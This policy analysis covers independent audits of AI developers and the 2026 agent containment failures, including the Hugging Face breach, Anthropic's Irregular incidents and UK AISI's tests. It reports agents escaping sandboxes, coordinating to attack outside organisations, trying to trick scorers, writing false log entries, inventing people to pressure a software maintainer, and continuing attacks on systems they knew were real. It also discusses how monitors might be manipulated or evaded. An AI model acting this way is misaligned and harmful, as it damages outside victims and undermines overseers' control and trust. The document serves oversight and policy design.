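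Credit ratings are the best-known example of what can go wrong when companies pay their own assessors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the securities they were selling. As Kalkar and colleagues recount, a bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could take the same securities to another. Investors relied on the grades, and many of the top-rated securities turned out to be backed by risky mortgages. The government had recognized these agencies, so official approval of assessors is not enough if the assessed company can shop around.

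Financial auditing has had the same problem. The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other work, then collapsed in 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audit and created a board, the PCAOB, to inspect auditors. Companies still pay their own auditors, and scandals still happen. In Germany, EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

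Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture raises a similar concern. NPR reported that Accenture, a consulting firm, provides Anthropic's first embedded evaluator and also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. A finding that those tools were unsafe could hurt Accenture's sales. When NPR asked about this, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention the possible conflict.

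There is a reasonable case for using a firm like Accenture. It can staff a large project quickly and is used to handling clients' secrets, and METR is also working inside Anthropic as a separate check. But a ban modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley might not cover the conflict of interest, because it applies to services an auditor sells to its client, while Accenture has an interest in promoting its client's product to others. California's broader test, whether a business relationship "would reasonably be expected to impair" independence, might cover it. Applying that test would require Accenture to disclose how much it earns from the other relationship.

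### The Gujarat trial

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when a company stops choosing and paying its auditor, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat, a state in western India, already required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The two-year trial covered 473 plants, and about half of them, picked at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

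- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- independent engineers repeated a sample of the auditors' readings;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, when in fact 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

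Much of this should carry over to AI, because an assessor who fears losing a client is under the same pressure in either industry. The pressure may even do more harm in AI, where an assessor can help its client without writing anything false, by choosing easier tasks or stopping the tests early. The Gujarat auditors had to write down a false number, which an engineer with the same instrument could expose.

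The remedy carries over less well to AI testing. The method for measuring particulates is settled, but two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree, as OpenAI and UK AISI did about GPT-6 Astra. A conflicting second result would therefore be weaker evidence that the first assessor had been lenient. Random assignment makes cosy relationships hard to build when there are many auditors and hundreds of plants, but a handful of AI developers could get to know every qualified assessor within a few years. The trial also introduced most of its changes together, so a legislature that copied only the pooled fee couldn't count on the same result.

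### Ways to protect the assessor

Pooled fees would remove the most direct pressure. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law make developers pay into a fund in advance, with fees based on the work their models require. A separate administrator, which neither developers nor IVOs would help govern, would then choose and pay the assessor. The fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the developers nor the original assessor could veto that work.

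The PCAOB, the US audit regulator, has been cited as a precedent, but its fees pay for inspecting auditors, and companies still pay for their own audits. The US drug regulator is a closer precedent. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that fund the review of their products, and they don't choose the reviewer. Illinois may already charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running its AI law, and it could extend those fees to pay for the audits.

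The administrator could assign assessors at random from those qualified. A developer would sometimes have good reason to object, for example if the assessor had just worked for a rival. The administrator could allow objections on listed grounds and then draw again, but a developer with unlimited objections would in effect choose its own assessor.

Rotation limits how long an assessor can work with the same developer. American law makes the lead partner on a company's financial audit step down after five years. Changing AI assessors at every six-month assessment would waste much of their time, because they need weeks to learn a company's systems, and would spread the developer's secrets widely. Replacing part of the team each year would reduce both problems.

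Accreditation is only useful if someone keeps checking the accredited organisations' work. Kalkar and colleagues recommend reviewing a mix of randomly chosen assessments, high-stakes ones and ones that drew complaints. They also suggest borrowing a practice from forensic science, where examiners unknowingly handle test cases mixed in with their real work. An AI version could involve giving an IVO a model with a planted fault and checking whether the IVO finds it. Researchers have already run such experiments. They are the closest AI equivalent to the repeated readings in Gujarat, because whoever planted the fault knows the right answer.

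Liability is harder to get right. A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, since a developer with a large legal budget could ruin a small nonprofit by suing over an unwelcome finding. But the draft would also protect an assessor that carelessly passed a dangerous model. A better rule would bar developers from suing over good-faith findings but let injured people sue an assessor for gross negligence, up to a limit it can insure.

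Pooled fees and planted faults look the most useful of these for AI because, unlike random assignment and rotation, they work even when there are few assessors.

### Should a mandate wait?

The field of AI evaluation is small. Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' own staff, and that many share the same social circles and views about AI risk. No institution yet certifies AI evaluators. If ten developers each had two assessments a year on the scale of Apollo's at OpenAI (six people for four months), the work would take 480 person-months, or roughly 40 people working full time. The AI industry is rich enough to employ that many people easily, but nonprofits would find it hard because they compete with the industry for staff.

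There are also few agreed methods for testing AI. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively, and that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. In California, the software industry group BSA argued that it was premature for a single state to create its own framework for IVOs. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, an earlier paper by the safety researchers Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, argued that compliance audits were inappropriate in many areas while standards were still emerging. Unlike BSA, the paper concluded that auditors should also assess risks and dangerous capabilities.

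If audits are required before auditors have good methods, auditors may fall back on checklists, and developers could then advertise a pass that means very little. The requirement may also make companies more guarded. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep some documents confidential.

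Waiting to require audits also has a drawback, because few people will train for a profession without guaranteed customers. Illinois left about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first audit year. The Daily Herald reported that legislators had moved the date from 2027 to 2028, and had clarified auditors' qualifications and the content of audits after concerns from Anthropic and others. A fixed date set in advance gives accounting firms, security companies and nonprofits a reason to hire now.

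The shortage is also worse for some kinds of audit than for others. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish audits of a company's governance, security, training design and deployment from evaluations of the AI system itself. An accountant can already check whether a developer held the reviews it promised, and a security firm can test how well the developer guards its model weights. But judging whether a model has learned to deceive its developer takes skills that few people have and methods that nobody has fully validated. A mandate could therefore begin with governance and security and add the harder questions as methods improve. Until then, auditors who answer a harder question should have to state whether their method has been validated for it, so that readers can judge how far to rely on the answer.

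## What did the containment failures of 2026 show?

One of the hardest questions for an auditor is what a model will do when it finds a way around its restrictions. In 2026, several developers and UK AISI learned part of the answer by accident when agents in training or safety tests acted against outside organisations.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never intended to release. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other companies. In a summary for Redwood Research under the same title,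 Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to the research model.

The agents' written reasoning shows that most were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but believed the scorer would check how they got them. The scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

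OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report describe several warnings that the company had. Agents in training began leaving notes for each other on 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May. An internal team noticed around that time, but the people who led the response to later alerts did not understand what the messages meant. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took offline the service that the agents had been abusing and blocked the weaknesses it knew of. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

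The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, and only because agents had also attacked its own systems and set off an alert the day before.

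California's law is unclear about what counts as "discovery", which would matter a great deal here. If it means the first time an employee saw the behaviour, OpenAI discovered the problem about six weeks before the breach. If it means the day the company understood what its agents had done to Hugging Face, discovery came nine days after the breach began.

METR and Redwood's inquiry can't settle why the warnings failed, because OpenAI limited it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. Three investigators spent six days on site and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, largely using AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR says it worried that the report might discourage developers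 from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for the access that the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, would have. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has called for something similar, with outside researchers leading or reviewing inquiries into the worst incidents and able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The decision of 27 June is probably the most instructive part of the episode for anyone writing rules, and the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

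### Other cases, and how long they went unnoticed

Anthropic started reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents among 141,006 runs, the earliest from April. In the most serious, agents took credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, an agent published malicious software that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company. The three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500.

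All three happened in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Both companies believed the environment was offline. An OpenAI model broke into a real website from an Irregular environment with the same kind of fault. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents there involving other developers.

Google and Meta have also disclosed cases. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga. Meta's incidents involved its coding model, Eastern Eye reported.

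UK AISI's case was different because the institute had given its agents internet access on purpose. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. Some agents also left accounts and files that later agents found and used. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol reused access that another developer's model had left behind.

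Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly". It stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the activity had already been going on for up to three days. AISI's *Incident Report* is more candid, saying that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

| Case | Date in 2026 | Stage | Who was affected | Time until the developer or tester noticed | Time until others were told |
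|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Internal safety test | Hugging Face and a few accounts on other services | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | Hugging Face after 9 days, the public after 10 |
| Anthropic at Irregular | From April | Contractor's safety test | Three organisations | Roughly three months or more for the earliest | Victims 3 days after discovery (one could not be reached at first), the public after 6 |
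| OpenAI at Irregular | Not given | Contractor's safety test | Owner of one website | Not given; Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | The public on 4 August |
| UK AISI | 25–28 July | Government safety test | Software maintainers and other GitHub users | Up to 3 days | The public 7 days after discovery |
| Google's Gemini | May | Training or testing | Three companies | Roughly four months to confirm | No separate figure |
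| Anthropic model's false tip to police | 18 July | Training or testing | Philadelphia police | 72 days | No separate figure |
| OpenAI training run | September | Training | No outside victim named | 15 minutes | The public by 29 October |

The September run is the only one of these incidents in which monitors built to catch such behaviour are known to have been active at the time. Several of the others came to light because another organisation had disclosed something. Hugging Face's post helped OpenAI understand its own alert, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic's findings reached Irregular two days before Irregular contacted OpenAI. Transparency therefore helped with containment, since a few of these breaches might otherwise still be unknown.

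Evidence is also lost during long delays. According to TechRadar, organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. The Australian government learned of the breach of its Medicare portal after 84 days, so if it followed that practice, it had less than a week to save the relevant records. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything, so they had no reason to keep their logs for longer.

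There is no agreed count of incidents. The Decoder reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. A TechRadar writer counts roughly 30 accounts disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party, but puts the likely total above 80. Part of the difference must come from what each source counts. The attack on Hugging Face can be counted as one incident or as 700 misbehaving agents, and Anthropic's three incidents can also be counted as six runs. A reporting rule could avoid most of this confusion by requiring both the number of organisations affected and the number of runs involved.

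### Why the limits failed

In the cases at Irregular, the environment was connected to the internet when people thought it wasn't. OpenAI's sandbox was harder to get out of. Its one deliberate opening was to an internal service that let agents install software, and the agents found previously unknown flaws in that service. These failures need different rules. A tester can catch the first kind before a run by trying to reach the internet from inside the sandbox. The tester would have found nothing wrong with OpenAI's sandbox this way, so a rule also has to require a second barrier that holds when the first one fails.

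Using a contractor made the first kind of mistake easier. Anthropic attributes its incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access, and says both sides could have checked the connections and logs more thoroughly. When two organisations share a test, each can assume the other has made these checks, so the contract should name the one responsible for them. A contractor that works for several developers can also spread one configuration error to all of them.

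All three organisations had switched off safeguards for testing, though not the same ones. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the usual filters and monitoring. UK AISI tested with the developers' cyber filters disabled. OpenAI removed its filters and used versions of the models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. A regulator would learn very little from an incident report that said only "safeguards off", because the phrase could describe any of these set-ups.

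Nobody was watching the runs closely enough as they happened. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not do so in this test. UK AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, which detected unusual data leaving the building's systems. Anthropic found its cases by reading old transcripts.

The tasks also contributed. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. METR says many of the agents involved had unintentionally been given an impossible task. At UK AISI, some faulty instructions led agents to believe they could succeed only by going out of bounds. An agent trained to persist and given no acceptable way to give up had little left to try except cheating.

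### Was it human error or the models' behaviour?

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access and asked them to break into a target. A model that believed this would naturally treat a real server as part of the exercise.

That explains how the attacks began better than why they continued. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out in all four of its runs that the system was real, and carried on each time. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its malicious software would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic's newest model, which the company used only for research, stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it had already broken in. Anthropic finds it somewhat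 encouraging that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

OpenAI judged its own models more harshly, concluding that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The transcripts support this conclusion. Agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway, and one that had stopped over such doubts resumed when another agent posted "GO". Training may also have encouraged this behavior. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and OpenAI found that the training reinforced this.

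But the agents' conduct varied. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Many looked for ways to alter their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small false entries. Greenblatt says the agents were mostly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Whatever the motive, false entries would mislead a monitor that relies on those records, so at least one set of logs has to be kept where the agents cannot alter it.

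UK AISI's position is between those of the two companies. It accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour, including giving agents open internet access without instructions on how to use it. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

I don't think the blame can be divided into percentages, and doing so would make little difference. People's mistakes gave the agents an opportunity, the models' tendencies determined what the agents did with it, and fixing either would have prevented much of the harm. The label still matters, because a developer that calls an incident a misconfiguration may repair the network and keep using the same model, while one that calls it misalignment may retrain the model and neglect the network. Incident reports should therefore have to cover both what let the agent out and what it did once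 it had evidence that its target was real.

### Can a dangerous ability be tested safely?

To find out the worst that a model can do, a tester has to remove its refusals and filters, give it a hard target and let it work for a long time. The model is also most likely to do damage under those conditions. OpenAI later measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. But a test with those restraints in place measures how the product behaves, and doesn't show what a thief could do by running stolen weights without them.

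Testers can cut off network access completely, and for many tests they should. But this makes tests less realistic, because real attackers use the internet to find tools and information, and an agent that fails for lack of a tool may look weaker than it is. UK AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a specific justification for internet access.

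A less drastic option is to allow connections only to approved sites. The list takes work to maintain, and an approved site can still be misused. Almost any tester's list would include GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed, and UK AISI's agent approached the maintainer there. Testers would have to set separate rules for downloading from a site and posting to it. They can also simulate the outside world, as UK AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

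Improving the test tasks takes fewer resources. UK AISI is adding checks that each task can be solved as intended, and OpenAI is training models to report a broken task and stop. But testers can't always tell an impossible task from a solvable one that no model has solved yet, and tasks of the second kind are the most useful for measuring a new model.

Live monitoring affects test results the least, because a monitor that only watches does not restrain the model. When testers switched off the filters, they accepted more danger in exchange for a more accurate measurement, but running without monitors saved money and gained them almost no accuracy. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Even that can be too slow, since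 Mythos 5's malicious software reached 15 systems in about an hour.

OpenAI says that securing its research environments has caused great cost and delays. A large developer can absorb these, but a small nonprofit tester may not. If a rule required expensive containment from everyone, developers could become the only organisations able to run the most dangerous tests, which would defeat the purpose of independent testing. One solution is to let outside testers work in a secure facility that a developer or a government already runs, provided they still choose the tests and keep their own copy of the results.

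### How much OpenAI's replay proves

In OpenAI's replay of the July breach, published on 29 October, the company's monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The trade publication Diario TI noted in *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* that this was the company's own reconstruction and that no independent validation had been published.

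Even if OpenAI carried it out perfectly, a replay is weaker evidence than a live case because recorded agents can't react. OpenAI had also already used the investigation to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so the replay partly tested whether they could detect what they had been adjusted to catch. The published result also omits how many false alarms the same monitors raise in an ordinary week, which matters because a monitor that flagged everything would have passed.

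More importantly, a replay doesn't test how staff respond to alerts. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the breach, and staff let the run continue. An extra 30 hours of warning would have helped only if somebody had used it to stop the agents. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity that triggers its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, but a replay can't show whether they would.

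The September escape, which the monitors flagged within 15 minutes, is better evidence on these points. Business Today reported that a person began reviewing the alert while the training run was still under way. The responder didn't know in advance that the alert was real. But this is only one case, and an escape that the monitors missed might not appear in any record.

OpenAI could get a better estimate by letting an outside team stage harmless escapes at unannounced times. It would then publish how many its security staff stopped, how quickly, and how many false alarms they handled over the same period. If the staff stopped all of 59 independent attempts, the team could say with 95 per cent confidence that the staff stop at least 95 per cent of escapes of that kind.

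## What would a containment rule require?

A containment rule must first define the limits it sets. People use "containment" to mean limits on what a model can do and reach while it runs, on who can copy its weights, or on where anyone may use it. Staged escapes would then show whether security staff can stop an agent that has exceeded its limits.

### Three limits, three rules

A developer can enforce one of these limits and fail to enforce another. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents got past the limit on what they could access. Securing the weights would not have stopped them, and neither would a ban on selling the research model, which OpenAI never meant to release.

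Even the best sandbox rule would not stop a thief from copying a model's weights and running it without the sandbox, filters or monitors. 80,000 Hours' *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* calls it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to the models than the US government has.

Model weights are easier to guard because they are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the developer caps the flow of data out of the cluster at one megabyte per second, copying the model takes about 23 days, which gives somebody time to notice. At 100 megabytes per second, it takes less than six hours. A thief could also compress the file or walk out with a disk, so a rule on copying also has to limit who can enter the building and who can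 open the files.

The third limit matters even if the other two hold. A model that behaves well in a sandbox may still be a bad choice for running part of a power grid. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that potential harm grows with an agent's access and with the stakes of the setting, and lists critical infrastructure, financial services and AI safety research as high-stakes settings. A rule on use would therefore list the settings a developer has assessed, and require a new assessment before anyone uses the model anywhere else.

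### What counts as a breach?

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 deal mostly with the first limit. They centre on control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight, and near-misses, which present a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. According to the National Law Review, the operator's policies can be "explicit or implicit", so an operator can't excuse its agent for emailing strangers on the grounds that no written rule forbade it. The agencies' examples include hacking, unauthorised payments and the movement of physical machinery.

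This definition compares what the agent did with what the operator wanted, and leaves out the people affected. For example, if an operator lets its agents use the whole internet, one of them could damage a stranger's website while doing exactly what the task called for. An operator with loose enough policies could say no control incident took place. The practices do help victims later, because they include notifying anyone whose system an agent compromised, even if the agent only passed through it on the way to its target. But an operator that has already decided nothing went wrong is unlikely to notify anyone.

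The definition also excludes actions directed by any "adversarial source", such as an attacker who hides instructions in a web page. The agencies have reason to exclude these cases, because a hijacked agent needs a different repair from one that strayed by itself, and the hijacking may already count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. But the agent crosses the same boundary in both cases, and the operator may take days to learn the cause.

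Some cases fit neither category, such as the agent that rejoined the Hugging Face attack when another agent posted "GO". If the second agent counts as an adversarial source, the definition excludes the first agent's conduct. A rule could avoid these problems by requiring operators to report every crossing of a stated limit and to give the cause separately, allowing "not yet known" as an answer.

### What must an operator have in place?

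The practices cover five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. ExecutiveGov notes that they draw on NIST's guidance for cybersecurity incidents, so much of the structure will be familiar to a company's security team.

Before a run begins, the operator should restrict each agent's access to what the task needs and, where possible, set up single-use infrastructure. This helps because agents leave things behind, as OpenAI's did in May when they started writing notes for each other. The operator should also know every way an agent could restart itself after a shutdown, and be able to cut it off quickly. The agencies tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". An operator that accepts this can't justify relying on a single barrier by saying that nobody knew about its flaw.

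The agencies also want people to prepare, with drills, a severity scale and a channel for outsiders to report trouble. The software maintainers whom UK AISI's agents approached could have used such a channel. The agencies also suggest testing the controls with both humans and AI, but The Vanguard USA quotes their warning to use AI for this only where straying agents "could not result in harm to critical systems". Senior leaders should be satisfied with the risk before a run starts. One risk assessment may cover several runs to save time, but it becomes outdated when the model improves or gets new tools. UK AISI made the mistake of relying on an outdated assessment when it came to internet access, so a rule should say when an assessment expires.

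To detect when an agent crosses its boundary, the operator must first define that boundary in writing. The operator then monitors the model, the harness around it, the machine it runs on and the network, because an agent may write misleading reasoning but the network log will still show the connections it made. Agents must have no way to alter the logs or interfere with the monitors. The operator should also attack its own monitors to find out what they miss. A monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's output, and the agent could write something to manipulate it, so the agencies advise operators to treat monitored output as a possible attack.

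When something goes wrong, the operator has to stop the agents without destroying the evidence. The agencies recommend automatically shutting down the affected runs and pausing similar agents. Operators should also have a shutdown policy for cases in which a monitor fails or is tampered with. Investigators will need the weights, the environment, time-stamped logs and the requests that the system refused, which show what the agent was trying to do. Wiping a compromised machine can prevent further harm but may destroy evidence of what happened, so somebody has to copy it first. People should verify the key facts and cross-check them with AI models from a different family than the one under investigation, which are presumably less likely to miss the same things. The National Law Review warns that keeping this material may conflict with companies' deletion schedules and privacy duties, and advises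 companies to resolve the conflict before an incident.

OpenAI's agents were back on the internet a day after testing resumed in July, which shows why recovery needs its own practice. The agencies say an operator should rebuild from verified copies of the weights and software, then confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. The operator should also check that the stronger controls would have caught the original incident, and record the risk that remains. OpenAI was more careful after the September escape. It disclosed in November that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

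If the incident happened during training, rebuilding the sandbox is not enough. Training strengthens whatever earned a reward, so a model that scored well by escaping may have learned to escape. Penalising only the escapes that the monitor caught could teach the model to avoid the monitor. The agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces escaping nor teaches the model to avoid the monitor. This will be hard to check, because the log will show no escapes whether the model has stopped escaping or is escaping undetected.

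The last three practices concern reporting. Operators should notify those affected and share timelines and transcripts with their security staff, meet any legal duties, and then voluntarily send details of incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA. These reports should explain what the agent did without instruction and why, which an ordinary breach report would not cover. Operators should also inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate. The practices are not binding, but the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct.

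### From the sandbox to the customer

The practices are mainly for training and evaluation. OpenAI's November account of its own protections also covers a model's move from research to use by staff and then by customers.

OpenAI confines models most tightly during research, when it has the least reason to trust them. A sandbox restricts the model's privileges, a virtual machine separates the work from the physical computer, and network and cloud perimeters cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also uses models to attack this system. Their attacks include trying to reach agents that should be isolated from them, a sensible addition after the agents in the July test found a way to talk to each other.

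OpenAI removes many of these barriers at the internal stage. Employees can give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level protections, and real-time monitoring for leaks of sensitive data and attempts to bypass security. This order is reasonable, since staff can't do much with a model that can't reach anything. But OpenAI removes the barriers based on evidence about alignment, and a model that recognises tests could produce that evidence by behaving well in them. If the review wrongly concludes that a model is aligned, an untrustworthy model will be working on the company's own code.

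It must therefore be clear who is responsible for the decision. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its leaders, "may" review whether the protections are sufficient. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's top leaders can reject the group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees these decisions. A rule could make the review compulsory and require top leaders to give written reasons whenever they overrule the group.

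At the external stage, customers use the model through OpenAI's servers, so the company can still withdraw it. Stopping a model in research used to be harder, because researchers run many kinds of job and constantly change the code. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service for stopping research jobs, which Raj (2026) describes in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each job has an identification number that it must include in every request for model output. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor or a person has ordered the job to stop, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds of the order. If Control Room fails, every job stops.

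OpenAI is trying to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but raising and checking an alert can take much longer. The company's targets allow 30 minutes to raise a severe alert and another 30 to check it, so an agent could run for about an hour, and the 35 seconds would be about 1 per cent of that. Because a monitor can order a stop without waiting for a person, a rule would achieve more by specifying which alerts must stop a job automatically than by shortening the 35 seconds. Control Room can't recall a program that an agent has already started on somebody else's computer, or stop a stolen copy of the model.

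OpenAI allows agents no live internet access in frontier training, the US agencies allow approved destinations through a monitored gateway, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allows access in its tests with a specific justification. Part of the difference comes from their work, because real tools are more useful for measuring hacking skill than for training a model. All three start from a closed network and make the operator justify any opening, and none relies on a sandbox alone. AISI, for example, added live monitoring before it resumed most of its tests. In October it called for new technical practices across the industry, and its December primer covers one area where it thinks best practice can help, which is keeping AI systems possible to monitor.

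### Can monitors keep relying on written reasoning?

The institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The chain of thought is often the most useful evidence. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper that proposes ways to measure this property, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperform those given only the actions. It also found that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

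Researchers have worried for some time that this will not last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose contributors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and UK AISI, called written reasoning a unique opportunity for oversight and warned that it may be fragile. There are several ways to lose this opportunity.

Process supervision trains a model's reasoning by rewarding good steps as well as good answers, and it might improve safety. But the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that it may require training the chain of thought, which would make the model somewhat harder to monitor. If a model loses reward whenever it writes that it plans to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing down the plan.

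*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor, but it also uses more computing power, so a company that shortens its models' reasoning to save money may lose evidence. Developers could also design models that do more of their reasoning in internal numbers, which would leave less text to read. A stronger model may also be able to solve a problem without writing out the steps a weaker one needed.

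Other evidence may not fill the gap. In a May 2026 report based partly on 25 expert interviews, AISI examined five sources of information for overseers, including written reasoning, observed behaviour and activity inside the model, and described how each could degrade. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. It proposes capability limits, the first of which would depend mainly on whether developers can still monitor their models.

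Losing this evidence could have a large effect. Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of attempted escapes when it can read honest reasoning and 60 per cent when it has to rely on actions. The share it misses rises from 10 to 40 per cent, so four times as many attempts go unnoticed with the same sandbox and the same number of attempts. A containment rule should therefore require developers to measure how often their monitors catch planted misbehaviour for every major version of a model. If the rate falls below the figure assumed in the safety case, the model should lose some of its access until another protection makes up the difference.

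### What would put a model on a level?

Requiring the strictest containment for every model would waste money on most of them, so many proposals use levels. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, set out five security levels for model weights, based on which attackers the defences should be able to stop. The first level covers amateurs, and the fifth covers the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Laboratories that handle microbes use a similar system of four biosafety levels. An open bench may be enough at the first level. At the fourth, which covers viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits or use sealed cabinets inside an isolated zone.

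RAND's levels describe how good the protection is, but someone still has to decide which models need which level. Developers mostly decide this by a model's capabilities. METR found that every company policy it studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help make biological weapons or automate AI research.

Biosafety is an imperfect guide to AI containment because a laboratory usually knows which virus it is handling, while a developer has to choose the containment for a training run before knowing what the model will be able to do. But biosafety levels also depend on the procedure, which is a useful precedent for AI. Growing a microbe in large quantities, for example, may call for more protection than examining a small sample. A model's containment level should likewise depend on its tools and access, and rise when somebody connects it to a new system.

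OpenAI had to make this decision in August 2026, when internal tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for hacking. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, the company paused internal work on the model until it could move that work to more secure systems. Acting as if the model had reached the threshold was the right default, because capability tests show only the minimum that a model can do.

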